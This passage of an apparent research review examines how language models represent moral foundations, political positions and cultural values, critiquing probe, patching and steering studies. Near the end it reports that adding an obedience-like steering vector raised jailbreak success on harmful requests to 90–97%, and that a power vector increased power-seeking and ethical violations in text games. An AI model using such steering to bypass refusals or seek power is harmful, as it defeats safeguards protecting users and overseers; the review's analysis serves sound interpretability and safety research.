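The true overlap may be larger, because noise in the fitted directions tends to lower the cosine between them. When Reblitz-Richardson refitted the probes to random resamples of the training pairs, the new directions had a cosine of about 0.8 with the originals. If the originals have a similar cosine with the directions that unlimited data would give, the average cosine without noise would be about 0.26 / 0.8², or 0.41.

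The common part could come from contrasting any unusual text with neutral text. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral probes the same way, for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. The average cosine between them was 0.013. When six non-moral probes shared one set of neutral sentences, the average rose to 0.53, close to the 0.5 calculated above for a shared baseline. The moral probes avoided this problem because each moral sentence had its own neutral partner.

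This is good evidence that the six moral directions share something, but weaker evidence that what they share is morality. Six kinds of wrongdoing have reason to overlap, unlike tense and topic, so six kinds of non-moral misfortune, such as illness and bad weather, would make a closer comparison. Reblitz-Richardson accepts that the shared part might be emotional charge and leaves controlling for it to future work.

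The directions also depend heavily on the dataset. In the larger OLMo-2 7B, Reblitz-Richardson made mean-difference directions from the moral sentences and from 30 of the published scenes that Yu and colleagues had expanded. The two directions for the same foundation had cosine similarities of only 0.07 to 0.21, while directions for different foundations within the moral sentences averaged 0.41. The care direction from the moral sentences was therefore less similar to the care direction from the scenes than to a typical direction for another foundation from the same sentences. Having only five scenes per foundation adds noise, but researchers shouldn't assume that care directions from different datasets are interchangeable.

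### Groups that don't match the theory

The cosines between the foundation directions do not reflect the division into individualizing and binding groups. At layer 7, the average cosine is 0.265 for pairs within a group and 0.260 for pairs across groups. The statistical test could not have reached significance, because six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, which makes 0.10 the lowest possible p-value.

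Reblitz-Richardson calls the pairing of care with sanctity the most consistent structure, because a clustering method grouped them at 10 of 16 layers. But the pair's cosine is below average in all three layers for which the paper prints cosines. The method may be grouping them only because the other four foundations merge first.

It is more persuasive that both studies, despite using different models and texts, found loyalty close to authority, and fairness closer to authority than to care. In Yu and colleagues' study, the loyalty result held in all 14 models and the fairness result in 12. Liberty is also close to authority in the table above, although liberty concerns resisting power and authority concerns respecting it. This may be because sentences about both mention people in charge.

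These results are not evidence for or against the theory as a description of people, because the theory's groups come from correlations across respondents. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) used a survey of 1,282 Norwegians for comparison. In that survey, care and fairness scores correlated at 0.61 and the binding foundations at 0.64 to 0.67, while correlations across the groups were 0.08 to 0.37. People who value loyalty tend to value authority, but that doesn't imply that sentences about betrayal resemble sentences about disobedience, which is what the cosines measure.

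### Why a moral probe may learn vocabulary

"Betrayed" and "greeted" differ in more than morality. A probe trained on such pairs could succeed by learning which words are usually bad. It would then give a high score to a sentence like "She refused to betray the woman".

The companion paper *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that a classifier given only the words in each sentence, without their order or a language model, reached 86% accuracy on the same 240 pairs. The near-perfect accuracy of the six probes is therefore weak evidence of moral understanding.

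Reblitz-Richardson wrote 200 harder pairs in which the moral difference depends on milder words read in context. In one pair, someone lies to her parents to protect her brother or to humiliate him. In another, a judge accepts a gift to free an innocent or a guilty prisoner. The pairs use four constructions that share almost none of these deciding words. A probe trained on three constructions and tested on the fourth reached 84.8%, while the word-based classifier reached 59.8%.

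This result rules out a memorised list of words as the explanation, but not a general sense of which words are pleasant. The word-based classifier treats "humiliate" and "guilty" as unrelated, so what it learns about one doesn't carry over to the other. A language model represents both as negative, so a probe for negativity would transfer well. A better baseline would use word vectors that capture similarity in meaning but ignore the rest of the sentence. The six foundation probes were also never trained on this harder training set.

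Yu and colleagues' vectors are less prone to the problem because both groups of scenes show someone breaking a rule. The moral scenes also had no consistent negative tone, as measured by an automatic sentiment score. But the vectors could still respond to subject matter, as when a vector for authority responds to teachers and bosses.

### Personas and vectors on a Norwegian questionnaire

Andersen and Dichas compared prompting with activation steering on the 30-item Norwegian questionnaire, which scores each foundation from 6 to 36. They measured how far a model's five scores were from the Norwegian average, using a squared distance (d²) that gives less weight to differences where people vary more.

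Three of the six models failed two control questions that attentive people answer correctly. Their average scores still looked close to human averages because their answers varied little and stayed near the middle of the scale. The researchers therefore drew their conclusions from the other three models, Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B.

A persona describing a typical Norwegian respondent reduced the distance by 44%, 62% and 77% respectively. Andersen and Dichas call the persona neutral, but its text describes the respondent's moral outlook as "moderate" and typical of Norwegians. Gemma's care and fairness scores started about 6 points above the Norwegian average, so asking for moderate views could close much of the gap without the model using any information about Norway. A persona asking only for moderate views would test this.

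For activation steering, the researchers subtracted the activations of one sentence from those of an opposite sentence and added five times the difference at layer 15. Gemma's scores show what happened:

| Steering | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 5.42 |
| Towards loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 | 5.67 |
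| Towards betrayal | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 1.87 |
| Towards individualizing | 28.6 | 32.9 | 30.7 | 30.5 | 31.6 | 8.34 |
| Towards binding | 17.1 | 22.9 | 22.1 | 21.5 | 23.2 | 8.65 |
| Norwegian average | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 | |

Pushing towards loyalty raised authority even more than loyalty, and lowered care and fairness by nearly 8 points each. Pushing towards the individualizing foundations, care and fairness, lowered both and raised the binding foundations. Both Qwen models did worse. When they were pushed towards loyalty, their five foundation scores ended up within 0.13 points of each other.

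The comparison gives prompting an advantage. A vector from a single pair of sentences carries every accidental difference between them, and the researchers chose its strength using a model that had failed the control questions. The result shows that this method is poor, but it doesn't rule out selective steering with moral directions. Yu and colleagues built better vectors but didn't measure side effects on other foundations, so nobody has yet shown that a moral vector changes one foundation without changing the others.

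### What a shifted score says about moral judgment

The table also shows why a human-like score can be a misleading measure of alignment. Steering Gemma towards betrayal brought it closer to the Norwegian average than any other setting in the table did, mostly by reducing the differences between foundations.

Scores can also change because the model handles the rating scale differently. When Andersen and Dichas reversed the scale so that 1 meant strong agreement, Qwen3-8B's chance of passing the control questions fell from 99% to about 30%. With the Norwegian persona, it passed about 98% of the time on the reversed scale, so the persona had changed whether the model used the scale's labels. Yu and colleagues report no such check, and they steered at the token from which the model predicts the digit.

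It is also unclear what the vectors represent. The care vector comes from scenes in which somebody is cruel, so it marks the presence of cruelty in a text rather than a commitment to preventing it. Steering the model along this vector might raise its care ratings because it values care more, or because its activations now resemble those for a text about cruelty, where care seems more relevant.

Finally, a model might rate obedience as a less important principle and still condemn the same disobedient acts when judging cases. This is especially plausible because *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) finds that information about which standard applies contributes only a few per cent to good-or-bad judgments. Reblitz-Richardson's dilemmas, which set two foundations against each other, offer a more direct test. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved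 painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of agony. If a vector changes how much weight a model gives to care, pushing along it should make the model defend the nurse more often, without making it more lenient towards a nurse who breaks protocol out of laziness.

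## Whether moral components respond to morality in particular

Given the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", a language model may assign a higher probability to "justified" than to "wrong". Researchers can find attention heads and SAE features that change this answer, but this doesn't show that these components respond to morality in particular. They could respond to the prompt's moral content, to judgments of conduct by any norm, including good manners and common sense, or to the word "morally".

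The studies of moral foundations can't settle whether moral components respond to morality in particular. Reblitz-Richardson compared moral directions with directions for concepts such as tense and topic, which don't involve judging what anybody did. Yu and colleagues subtracted scenes in which someone breaks a convention when they built their foundation vectors, but this doesn't show which parts of a model produce a judgment.

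Davide Liga, Liuwen Yu and Matteo Magnini designed the experiments in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* to distinguish the three possibilities. They tested the base and Instruct versions of seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and wrote down their main hypotheses before running any model on the new material.

### Phrases that differ in one respect

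The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by one to three tokens. In each pair, one phrase is better than the other by a particular standard.

| Standard | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Prudence (one's own interests) | 37 | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
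| Aesthetics | 24 | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
| None (descriptive) | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought |

Five annotators rated 242 candidate pairs without knowing the intended categories. For each pair, they chose the better version and scored from 0 to 3 how much the difference involved each standard. The researchers kept 227 of the pairs. The moral pairs had an average moral rating of 2.8, compared with 0.2 for the 107 normative pairs, which concerned prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or evidence.

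Every phrase appeared in two main frames, one ending in "is morally" and the other in "is". Models seldom continue a bare "is" with a word of approval or disapproval, so two fixed sentences came first, one calling a sunny day good and the other calling a flat tire bad. A prompt's score is the total probability of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable" and "good", minus that of 14 negative ones. The gap is the better version's score minus the worse version's.

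A head that handles moral content should account for more of the gap on moral pairs than on normative pairs, in both frames. A head that handles norms in general should account for about as much of the gap on both kinds of pair. A head that responds only to the word "morally" should account for none of the gap when that word is missing.

### Copying a head's output between prompts

Activation patching measures what one part of a model contributes to an answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the second and records the answer. The researcher then runs the second prompt again, replacing one component's activation with the stored one. If the answer changes from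 Rome to Paris, that component carries information that the model uses to choose the city.

The result of patching depends on how the prompt is corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted a landmark's name with random noise instead of swapping in another landmark, the effect of patching feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL peaked two to five times higher. They recommend swapping names, because noise gives the model inputs unlike those it normally processes.

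Liga and colleagues ran the worse version of each pair and copied one head's output from the better version. The head's effect on that pair is

e = (score with the copied output) − (score without it).

Both versions have the same number of tokens, so the researchers could copy a head's output position by position. They did this for every head and every pair.

### Three errors that exaggerate specificity

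An earlier search, on 73 moral pairs and 32 controls about matters such as the weather, showed how easily a head can look moral.

The simplest mistake is to compare heads' raw effects on moral pairs and controls. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on moral pairs, because the average effect of all heads was 2.25 times as large on those pairs. Suppose a head moves the score by 0.06 on a moral pair where all heads' effects add up to 0.60, and by 0.03 on a control where they add up to 0.30. Its raw effect is twice as large on the moral pair, but its share of the total is 10% both times. The researchers therefore divided the size of each head's effect by the sum for all heads on the same pair.

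Controls in a different frame cause another error. The original controls ended in phrases such as "is typically", so anything that responds to "morally" would separate them from the moral prompts. The researchers exchanged the endings and measured the average activation of 91 SAE features in Llama-3.2-1B that had seemed to be moral:

| | Neutral ending | Ending in "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral phrases | 0.007 | 0.150 |
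| Neutral phrases | 0.001 | 0.096 |

The features responded far more to a phrase's last word than to its subject matter. A neutral phrase ending in "morally" activated them about 14 times as strongly as a moral phrase without that word.

Testing components on the same pairs used to select them is also a mistake. Any two sets of prompts divide the effect among the heads a little differently, so the strongest heads for one set will tend to look specialised for it. In Llama-3.2-1B, the top head's share was 2.43 times as large on the moral pairs used to select it as on normative pairs. On new pairs with the word "morally", the same ratio averaged 1.12 across the top heads of all 14 models, with an interval that includes 1. The older normative pairs also had larger edits, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

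### Theft and bad manners use the same heads

For the main test, the researchers took the ten highest-ranked heads in each model from the earlier search and measured their combined share on the new pairs. A ratio of 1 means the heads carry the same share on both kinds of pair.

| Comparison | With "morally" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral / normative | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Normative / descriptive, about a thing | 1.19 | 1.21 |
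| Normative / descriptive, about a person | 1.11 | 1.00 |

The ratio for moral against normative pairs has a 97.5% interval of 0.92 to 1.07 with the word and 0.84 to 0.96 without it. Both intervals lie between 0.8 and 1.25, the range the researchers had decided in advance to treat as no meaningful specificity. Without the word, the ratio is slightly below 1, but this shortfall depends on the method. The ratio is 0.98 when the score uses log-odds, which are close to the measure that Zhang and Nanda recommend, and 1.03 when the direction of copying is reversed, from the worse version into the better one.

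The heads don't merely react to the word "morally". Without it, they still carry four to five times the share of ten random heads.

Even "normative" may be too narrow a label for these heads. The researchers added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is in question, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads carried the same share on these pairs as on normative pairs. The heads seem to serve evaluation in general, though their share is somewhat smaller when the phrase is about a thing.

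Because the flawed earlier search might have missed heads that are specific to morality, Liga and colleagues chose ten new heads using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. The moral-to-normative ratios were 1.04 with the word and 0.99 without it. They also chose heads using normative pairs, and the normative-to-moral ratios were 1.01 and 1.12 respectively. The heads chosen on moral pairs were no more specialised than those chosen on normative pairs.

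The researchers tested whether the models need the original ten heads by replacing each head's output with its average. With the word "morally", this removed 23% of the gap on moral pairs and 28% on normative pairs in the median model. They also ran the test on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments. Half the scenarios are acceptable, such as training a dog to shake hands, and half are unacceptable, such as smothering a baby. Replacing the heads' outputs removed 37 to 39% of the difference between the two classes' average scores, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads.

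The heads therefore matter for sentences that the researchers didn't write. But every ETHICS scenario is moral, so this test can't show whether the heads are specific to morality. Removing them also weakened the model's verdicts more than it reduced the model's ability to separate the two classes. The median AUC for the three kinds of prompt started at 0.90, 0.89 and 0.93, and removing the heads lowered it by 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06 respectively. If the scores follow bell curves, the gap between the classes shrank by only 16 to 24% relative to the spread within them. Much of the 37 to 39% loss came from all the scores moving closer together.

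### SAE features that detect a word

The frame problem appeared in more than one SAE. The researchers tested features from the earlier search in 14 SAEs across seven of the models. When descriptive phrases ended in "morally", the features reached 70 to 99% of their activation on moral phrases. When moral phrases ended in a plain "is", activation fell to between 1 and 33% of its level with "morally". "Socially" produced about half as much activation as "morally", and opening the sentence with "Morally speaking" made almost no difference. The features mostly respond to the last word of the prompt, which is also where the researchers measured them.

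The models may still have features for moral content. With the word present, 13 of the 14 SAEs reproduced the difference between the two versions of a pair less accurately than a guess of no difference would have. And without the word, removing features chosen to separate moral from normative pairs cut the gap on held-out moral pairs by 5 to 10% in four of the ten SAEs tested, and had less effect on the other pairs.

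### One direction for approval, another for the standard

The researchers also built a stance direction, the mean difference between acceptable and unacceptable versions, and added it at the last token, three quarters of the way through the model. In all 14 models, one step raised the scores of both versions by 40 to 240% of the pair's usual gap, for moral, normative and descriptive pairs alike. Stance directions built from moral pairs alone and from normative pairs alone had cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.94 with each other.

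Someone who built this vector from moral pairs and tested it only on moral prompts would see strong, reliable steering and might call it a moral direction, even though it also works on hedges and harvests. Because it acts late in the model, it may do little more than make words like "good" more likely. This problem differs from non-identifiability, in which many vectors have the same effect, because here a single vector has the same effect on several concepts.

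If Reblitz-Richardson's six moral directions mostly separate wrongdoing from neutral acts, a general direction for disapproval might also explain what they have in common. This is only a conjecture, because the two studies used different models. Researchers could test it by training probes for bad manners and careless reasoning in Reblitz-Richardson's model.

The models do encode which standard applies. After five worked examples and a phrase followed by "is a matter of", they assigned the highest probability to the annotators' standard 81 to 92% of the time, where chance is 20%. To test whether this information affects the verdict, the researchers used a Jacobian lens, a linear approximation of a model's remaining layers that links directions in an earlier layer to next-word probabilities. They fitted it to the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters and found the direction that separates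 moral words from words for the other standards.

When the word "morally" was absent, removing this category direction or replacing it with another standard's direction reduced the gap on moral pairs by 2 to 11%. The reduction was specific to moral pairs in seven of the eight models, but in only one when the word was present.

The same lens separated moral from normative pairs with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99, so a linear readout can recover the standard almost perfectly even though removing its direction hardly changes the answer. The direction's true contribution may be larger, because removal at a single layer can understate a direction's role, as it did for refusal. A classifier also identified the standard from the output of the ten selected heads with 83% accuracy, but it did equally well with ten random heads.

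Neurons that seem to respond to morality can also be responding to a scenario's subject matter. In four Llama models, replacing the activity of a few hundred neurons with its average cut the gap by 5 to 9% on moral pairs and by at most 2% on the others. The researchers then wrote pairs of scenarios that differ only in who bears the consequences. For example, driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt is a moral matter, while leaving your own unfastened is mainly imprudent. In Llama-3.2-1B, the neurons mattered about equally for both kinds of scenario (5.9% and 5.4%), so they seem to respond mostly to the situation rather than to morality.

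### Short phrases, small models and no chat format

These experiments test how models complete short English phrases. The Instruct models received plain text without conversation markers, so they may produce verdicts differently when a user asks for advice. The largest models tested have 14 billion parameters, and much larger ones could have more specialised components.

The results also depend on reading the models' verdicts from words such as "good" and "wrong". In another test, the models chose between the two versions of a pair, labelled A and B. Removing the selected heads then had a larger effect than removing any of 20 random sets of heads in only six of the 14 models for moral pairs and seven for normative pairs. Written explanations might rely on still other components. The search also ranked heads one at a time, so it could miss a moral computation spread across many heads.

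### A proposal for testing political directions

The political steering experiments described earlier had no comparable controls. The design below is a proposal for adding them.

A direction fitted to partisan text could respond to left–right position, approval of the text's subject, emotional tone or party names. Tam's tweet direction would be a good one to test first, because one of its strongest features responds to attacks on the Biden administration, which can combine all four.

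Party names alone can change how a model rates a statement. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) gave four models 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos, with different party labels or none. Attributing a statement to the Greens raised the probability that a model rated it as positive about immigration by 13.9 percentage points, while attributing it to the far-right Freedom Party raised the probability of a negative rating by 17.2 points.

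Sentiment also affected ideology labels in Chatterjee's (2026) *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, which analysed 9,830 news articles. More positive sentiment towards Donald Trump moved the labels to the right. Across partisan topics, such effects were roughly two to three times as large for models without task-specific training as for human experts. Chatterjee estimated the sentiment of existing articles instead of changing it, so other differences between the articles may contribute to these effects. Using pairs of texts that differ only in sentiment would reduce that problem.

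Approval and political position are hard to separate because supporting a policy usually involves both. A grid of four statements can do it:

| Policy | A speaker supports it | A speaker opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher minimum wage | Left | Right |
| Lower business taxes | Right | Left |

Changing "supports" to "opposes" lowers approval in both rows but moves the political position in opposite directions. Let a be the resulting change in a direction's reading for the minimum wage row and b the change for the other row, with higher readings meaning more conservative. Then (a + b)/2 measures the response to approval and (a − b)/2 measures the response to position. If a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, these are 0.4 and 0.1, so the direction responds mostly to approval. Someone who tested only the minimum wage would still see what looks like a clear political effect.

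Other pairs would isolate the remaining explanations:

- For tone, a senator calmly or angrily defends the same tax cut.
- For party names, Democrats or Republicans propose the same specific policy. Vague statements would work badly, because a reader can reasonably infer different policies from different parties.
- For individual reputations, an invented person replaces a known politician. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) describes a version of this control that keeps the politician's gender, birth year and country.
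- For approval without politics, a critic praises or condemns a restaurant.

People with different political views should rate the pairs without knowing their categories. For each accepted pair, researchers would then swap the direction's natural values between the two versions, as Che and Li did, with issues not used to fit the direction. They should also run the reverse test by fitting a direction to restaurant reviews and testing it on political statements.

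Half of the prompts should ask for a political label and half shouldn't mention politics. The answer words should be chosen carefully, since "right" counts as approval in the moral experiments but could mean conservative here. Testing chat prompts and longer answers would show whether the result extends beyond single words. If exchanging the values changed judgments of restaurants as much as positions on taxes, a monitor using that direction could report a political shift when the model had only become more critical.

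## Directions for cultural and personal values

A direction that changes a model's political or moral answers may track something broader, such as approval, and it is hard to tell by testing that direction alone. For a stricter test, researchers can use a theory of how different values relate to one another, build a direction for each value in it, and check whether the angles between the directions match the theory's predictions.

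### A circle of values and a map of countries

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed that people everywhere recognise ten basic values but rank them differently. He arranged them in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Neighbouring values are compatible. Benevolence, for example, is concern for the people one is close to, and universalism extends that concern to everyone and to nature. Values on opposite sides conflict, as when seeking power over people gets in the way of treating them as equals. The circle comes from questionnaires, in which people's ratings of neighbouring values tend to go together, although real answers fit it only approximately.

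The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, compares countries. It uses the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions. As *Measuring the Machine* (2026) explains, the map comes from factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying scales behind the correlations among many answers. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values. Five questions place a country on each axis. These answers mark the traditional and survival ends:

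| Traditional | Survival |
|---|---|
| God is very important | Security matters more than self-expression |
| Children should learn obedience and faith rather than independence | Not very happy |
| Abortion is never justifiable | Homosexuality is never justifiable |
| Strong national pride | Would not sign a petition |
| More respect for authority would be good | One must be careful about trusting people |

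### The angles between twenty value vectors

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested a finer version of Schwartz's circle with 20 values. It used 200 questions per value, each with two answers. One supports the value and is usually a human-written argument from an existing dataset. The other, written by a language model, is meant to be neutral about the value. The simplest value vector is the mean difference between the activations for the two kinds of answer.

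The researchers then subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one, which removes whatever they have in common, such as the difference between human and machine writing. They compared the cosine of each pair with a prediction:

T = cos(18° × k),

where k is the number of steps between the two values by the shorter way round the circle. Neighbours should have a cosine of 0.95, values a quarter of the circle apart 0, and opposite values −1. Schwartz's theory is firmer about the order of the values than about their exact spacing, so Spearman's rank correlation across the 190 pairs is the fairest measure.

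| Source of the vectors | Qwen3.5-9B, base | Qwen3.5-9B, Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activations, no contrast | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Mean difference | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| SAE features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Three optimised methods | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.11 |

The optimised methods search for a vector that makes the model more likely to choose the value-aligned answer. In the Qwen base model, they raised the rate of aligned choices by 5.5 to 9.6 percentage points, not far below the mean difference's 11.7, but their vectors do not form a circle. The vectors are non-identifiable in practice, because any vector that changes the answer satisfies the search. In Llama, however, the optimised vectors also steered much less well than the mean difference, with gains of 6.0 to 7.5 points against 17.6.

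Larger models match the circle better. With the mean-difference method, the correlation rises from 0.25 to 0.46 between the 0.8B and 9B versions of Qwen3.5, and from 0.13 to 0.41 between the 1B and 12B versions of Gemma-3. Comparisons between model families are less reliable, because the paper reports both 0.37 and 0.50 for the same method in Llama 3.1 8B, a gap as large as many of those between families.

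Some of the circle may come from overlapping labels. The human-written arguments often carry several value labels, and 9,324 of them yielded about 25,500 question pairs. If arguments that appeal to benevolence often appeal to universalism too, the two vectors will be similar because they come from similar arguments. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis with a sample in which about half the arguments had a single label. In Qwen, the correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.32 for the mean difference and from 0.51 to 0.31 for SAE features. In Llama, the correlation for the mean difference fell only from 0.50 to 0.43. They note that the correlation for plain average activations also fell, and attribute the drop partly to the different mix of examples. But those averages come from the same arguments, so overlapping labels would inflate their correlation too.

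Subtracting the average can also make two values look opposed when the model represents them as unrelated. Suppose the vectors for achievement and benevolence are m + u and m − u, where m is the part that all values share and u is perpendicular to m and equally long. Their cosine is 0 before subtraction and −1 after it.

The same caution applies to a more practical test, in which the researchers steered the model towards each value and measured how often it chose answers aligned with each of the other 19. With vectors from the averaging methods, values near the target on the circle tended to gain more than distant ones. The paper describes this as lifting compatible values and suppressing opposing ones. But the analysis first subtracts the average effect of each steering vector and the average gain of each tested value, so a "suppressed" value may also have gained, only less than those averages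 would predict.

### Values expressed unprompted and on request

A chat model may give ambitious career advice because it usually answers that way (its default stance) or because a prompt told it to value achievement (an adopted perspective). In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked whether the model uses the same directions in both cases.

One study collected 26,334 real user questions relevant to Schwartz's ten values. Chat models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered them with and without a prompt to prioritise a particular value, and GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed that value. The mean difference between the two groups gave one vector for unprompted expression and another for prompted expression.

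The unprompted vector separates answers that express achievement from answers that don't, rather than measuring how much the model values achievement. The two kinds of answers can respond to different questions. In the paper's example, the first is advice on getting a higher salary, and the second is advice on not basing one's self-worth on productivity. The vector may therefore partly encode the topic of the question.

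For each value, the two vectors have a positive cosine, which is evidence that they overlap. Han and colleagues split them into a shared axis, which captures as much of both as possible, and a difference axis at right angles to it. If the vectors are equally long, these axes lie along their sum and difference, and the shared axis accounts for (1 + c)/2 of their total squared length, where c is their cosine. That is 50% even when c = 0, so the method finds a "shared" axis for any two vectors, whether or not they overlap.

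In a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, most of the differences among the ten shared value axes lie in a plane. Two components explain 72.5% of the variance across the axes, compared with about 22% for ten directions at right angles to one another.

Fitting on a plane doesn't show that the values form a circle, because two or three tight clusters would also fit on one. To test for a circle, Han and colleagues rotated and rescaled the arrangement to match Schwartz's. For his four broad groups of values, the fit (R²) was about 0.6 to 0.7. If this means matching four points to the corners of a square, it is weak evidence, because four random points would average 0.5 when reflection is also allowed. The fit for all ten values is more informative, because ten random points would average only about 0.17. That fit was significantly better than random. The difference axes showed no circle.

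To see what the prompted vector adds, the researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each vector, then repeated the test after removing the part that lay along the other vector. They gave the model Schwartz's questionnaire in five languages and scored its answers on the questionnaire's six-point scale.

| Vector | Average rise in score |
|---|---|
| Unprompted | 1.74 |
| Prompted | 2.21 |
| Unprompted, overlap removed | 0.47 |
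| Prompted, overlap removed | 1.62 |

Removing the overlap also shortens a vector, which may explain some of the loss. Even so, the prompted vector kept most of its effect.

Much of this extra effect seems to be obedience. For each value, Han and colleagues subtracted the unprompted vector from the prompted one. The ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476. They then added the average difference to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while prompting it to comply with harmful requests. The success rate of these attacks rose from 13% to 97% on one benchmark and from 24% to 90% on another.

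The way the vector is built may explain this. When a prompt instructs a model to value stimulation, an answer that doesn't express stimulation also fails to follow the prompt. The mean difference therefore reflects both whether answers express stimulation and whether they follow the prompt. A political direction extracted by asking a model to play a conservative could have the same problem.

The vectors also changed behavior outside value questionnaires. On MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that tracks unethical conduct, steering with the unprompted power vector raised power-seeking by 6.6% and ethical violations by 9.0%. The unprompted benevolence vector lowered them by 3.2% and 9.8%. Transfer between languages was less reliable. English vectors raised questionnaire scores in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean in the 7B model, but the unprompted vectors lowered the average Korean score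 by 1.61 points in the 1.5B model.

### Unwanted movement on the cultural map

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) turns the map's ten survey questions into 600 dilemmas at work, in the family and in legal settings. One asks whether to support replacing religious holidays with elective ones. The model chooses between options A and B, and the probabilities of the two letters determine its place on the map. This avoids refusals, which affected up to 30% of Llama's answers when it was asked the survey questions directly.

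The validation results are mixed. The researchers asked 65 people in Vietnam both the survey questions and matching dilemmas. They report a significant relationship between the two sets of answers for six of the ten questions, but the correlation for one of the six, trust, is negative. People who said that most people can be trusted tended to choose the trusting option less often in the dilemmas.

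To steer along an axis, the researchers took the mean difference between the two options' activations on half the dilemmas and added it at four layers, scaled by a strength α. The models stopped moving on the map when α reached about 0.5 to 0.6. Some limit is unavoidable because the position depends on probabilities, which can't go above 1. These values of α are modest, since by the published formula α = 1 would add the full mean difference.

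Steering along one axis also moved the models along the other. Dang and colleagues measure this with the entanglement ratio,

E = |movement on the other axis| / |movement on the intended axis|.

A ratio of 0 means perfect control, and a ratio of 1 means that the unwanted movement is as large as the intended one.

| Model | Vector alone | Vector with a country prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.77 | 0.73 |
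| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.81 | 0.74 |

The researchers suggest that this mirrors human societies, because the two axes correlate at 0.474 across countries. But if the axes have equal spread, a country one unit higher on one axis is on average only 0.47 units higher on the other, and steering with the vector alone causes considerably more unwanted movement than that.

The entanglement between the two axes may also come from the survey questions. Acceptance of homosexuality counts towards self-expression, while acceptance of abortion counts towards secular-rational values. Steering a model along a general direction for social liberalism would change both answers and so move the model along both axes. Fitting the vectors without these two questions would show how much of the entanglement the questions cause.

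Combining the vector with a prompt brought models closest to a target country. Qwen's distance from India's position fell from 3.59 units to 0.63, but Llama's fell only from 2.45 to 1.86. The setup favored a close match, because the prompt described a person with the country's average answers to the same ten questions, and the researchers chose the steering strength that brought the model closest to each country on a separate set of dilemmas.

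### Chinese social values in six languages

In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied twelve values that match the "core socialist values" promoted by the Chinese Communist Party. Four concern the nation (such as prosperity and harmony), four society (such as freedom and the rule of law) and four the individual (such as patriotism and integrity). They used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write dilemmas based on topics from the state newspaper *People's Daily*. They kept 14,400 after filtering and translated these into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish, for a total of 86,400.

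Each dilemma offers a choice between upholding the value and putting short-term or personal gain first. The vectors for integrity and patriotism may therefore both encode little more than unselfishness. Applying each vector to the dilemmas for the other eleven values would show how specific it is.

Vectors from the Chinese dilemmas increased agreement with the value-aligned behaviour in all five other languages. As with the English political directions tested in Turkish, this suggests that the vectors encode more than vocabulary. The result doesn't show that the model represents how Russian or Arabic speakers understand these values, because the dilemmas were translated from Chinese.

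The size of the effect depended mostly on the model. On Chinese dilemmas, steering raised Mistral-7B's agreement score from 63.6 to 83.4, but the much larger Qwen2.5-32B gained only 2.4 points from a starting score of 89.0. The effect also differed between values. In Qwen3-8B, steering in Chinese raised the share of choices that upheld the rule of law by 15.6 percentage points, while the share that upheld freedom fell by 0.2 points.

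Xu and colleagues also tried to steer only when a value is relevant. At each selected layer, they compute the cosine between the current activation h and the value vector v, and add αv only if the cosine exceeds a threshold. Steering lowered Qwen3-8B's score by less than half a percentage point on three groups of general knowledge questions, while a method based on SAE features lowered it by 5 to 7 points. The smaller drop could come from the threshold preventing steering on unrelated questions, such as those about chemistry, or from weaker steering.

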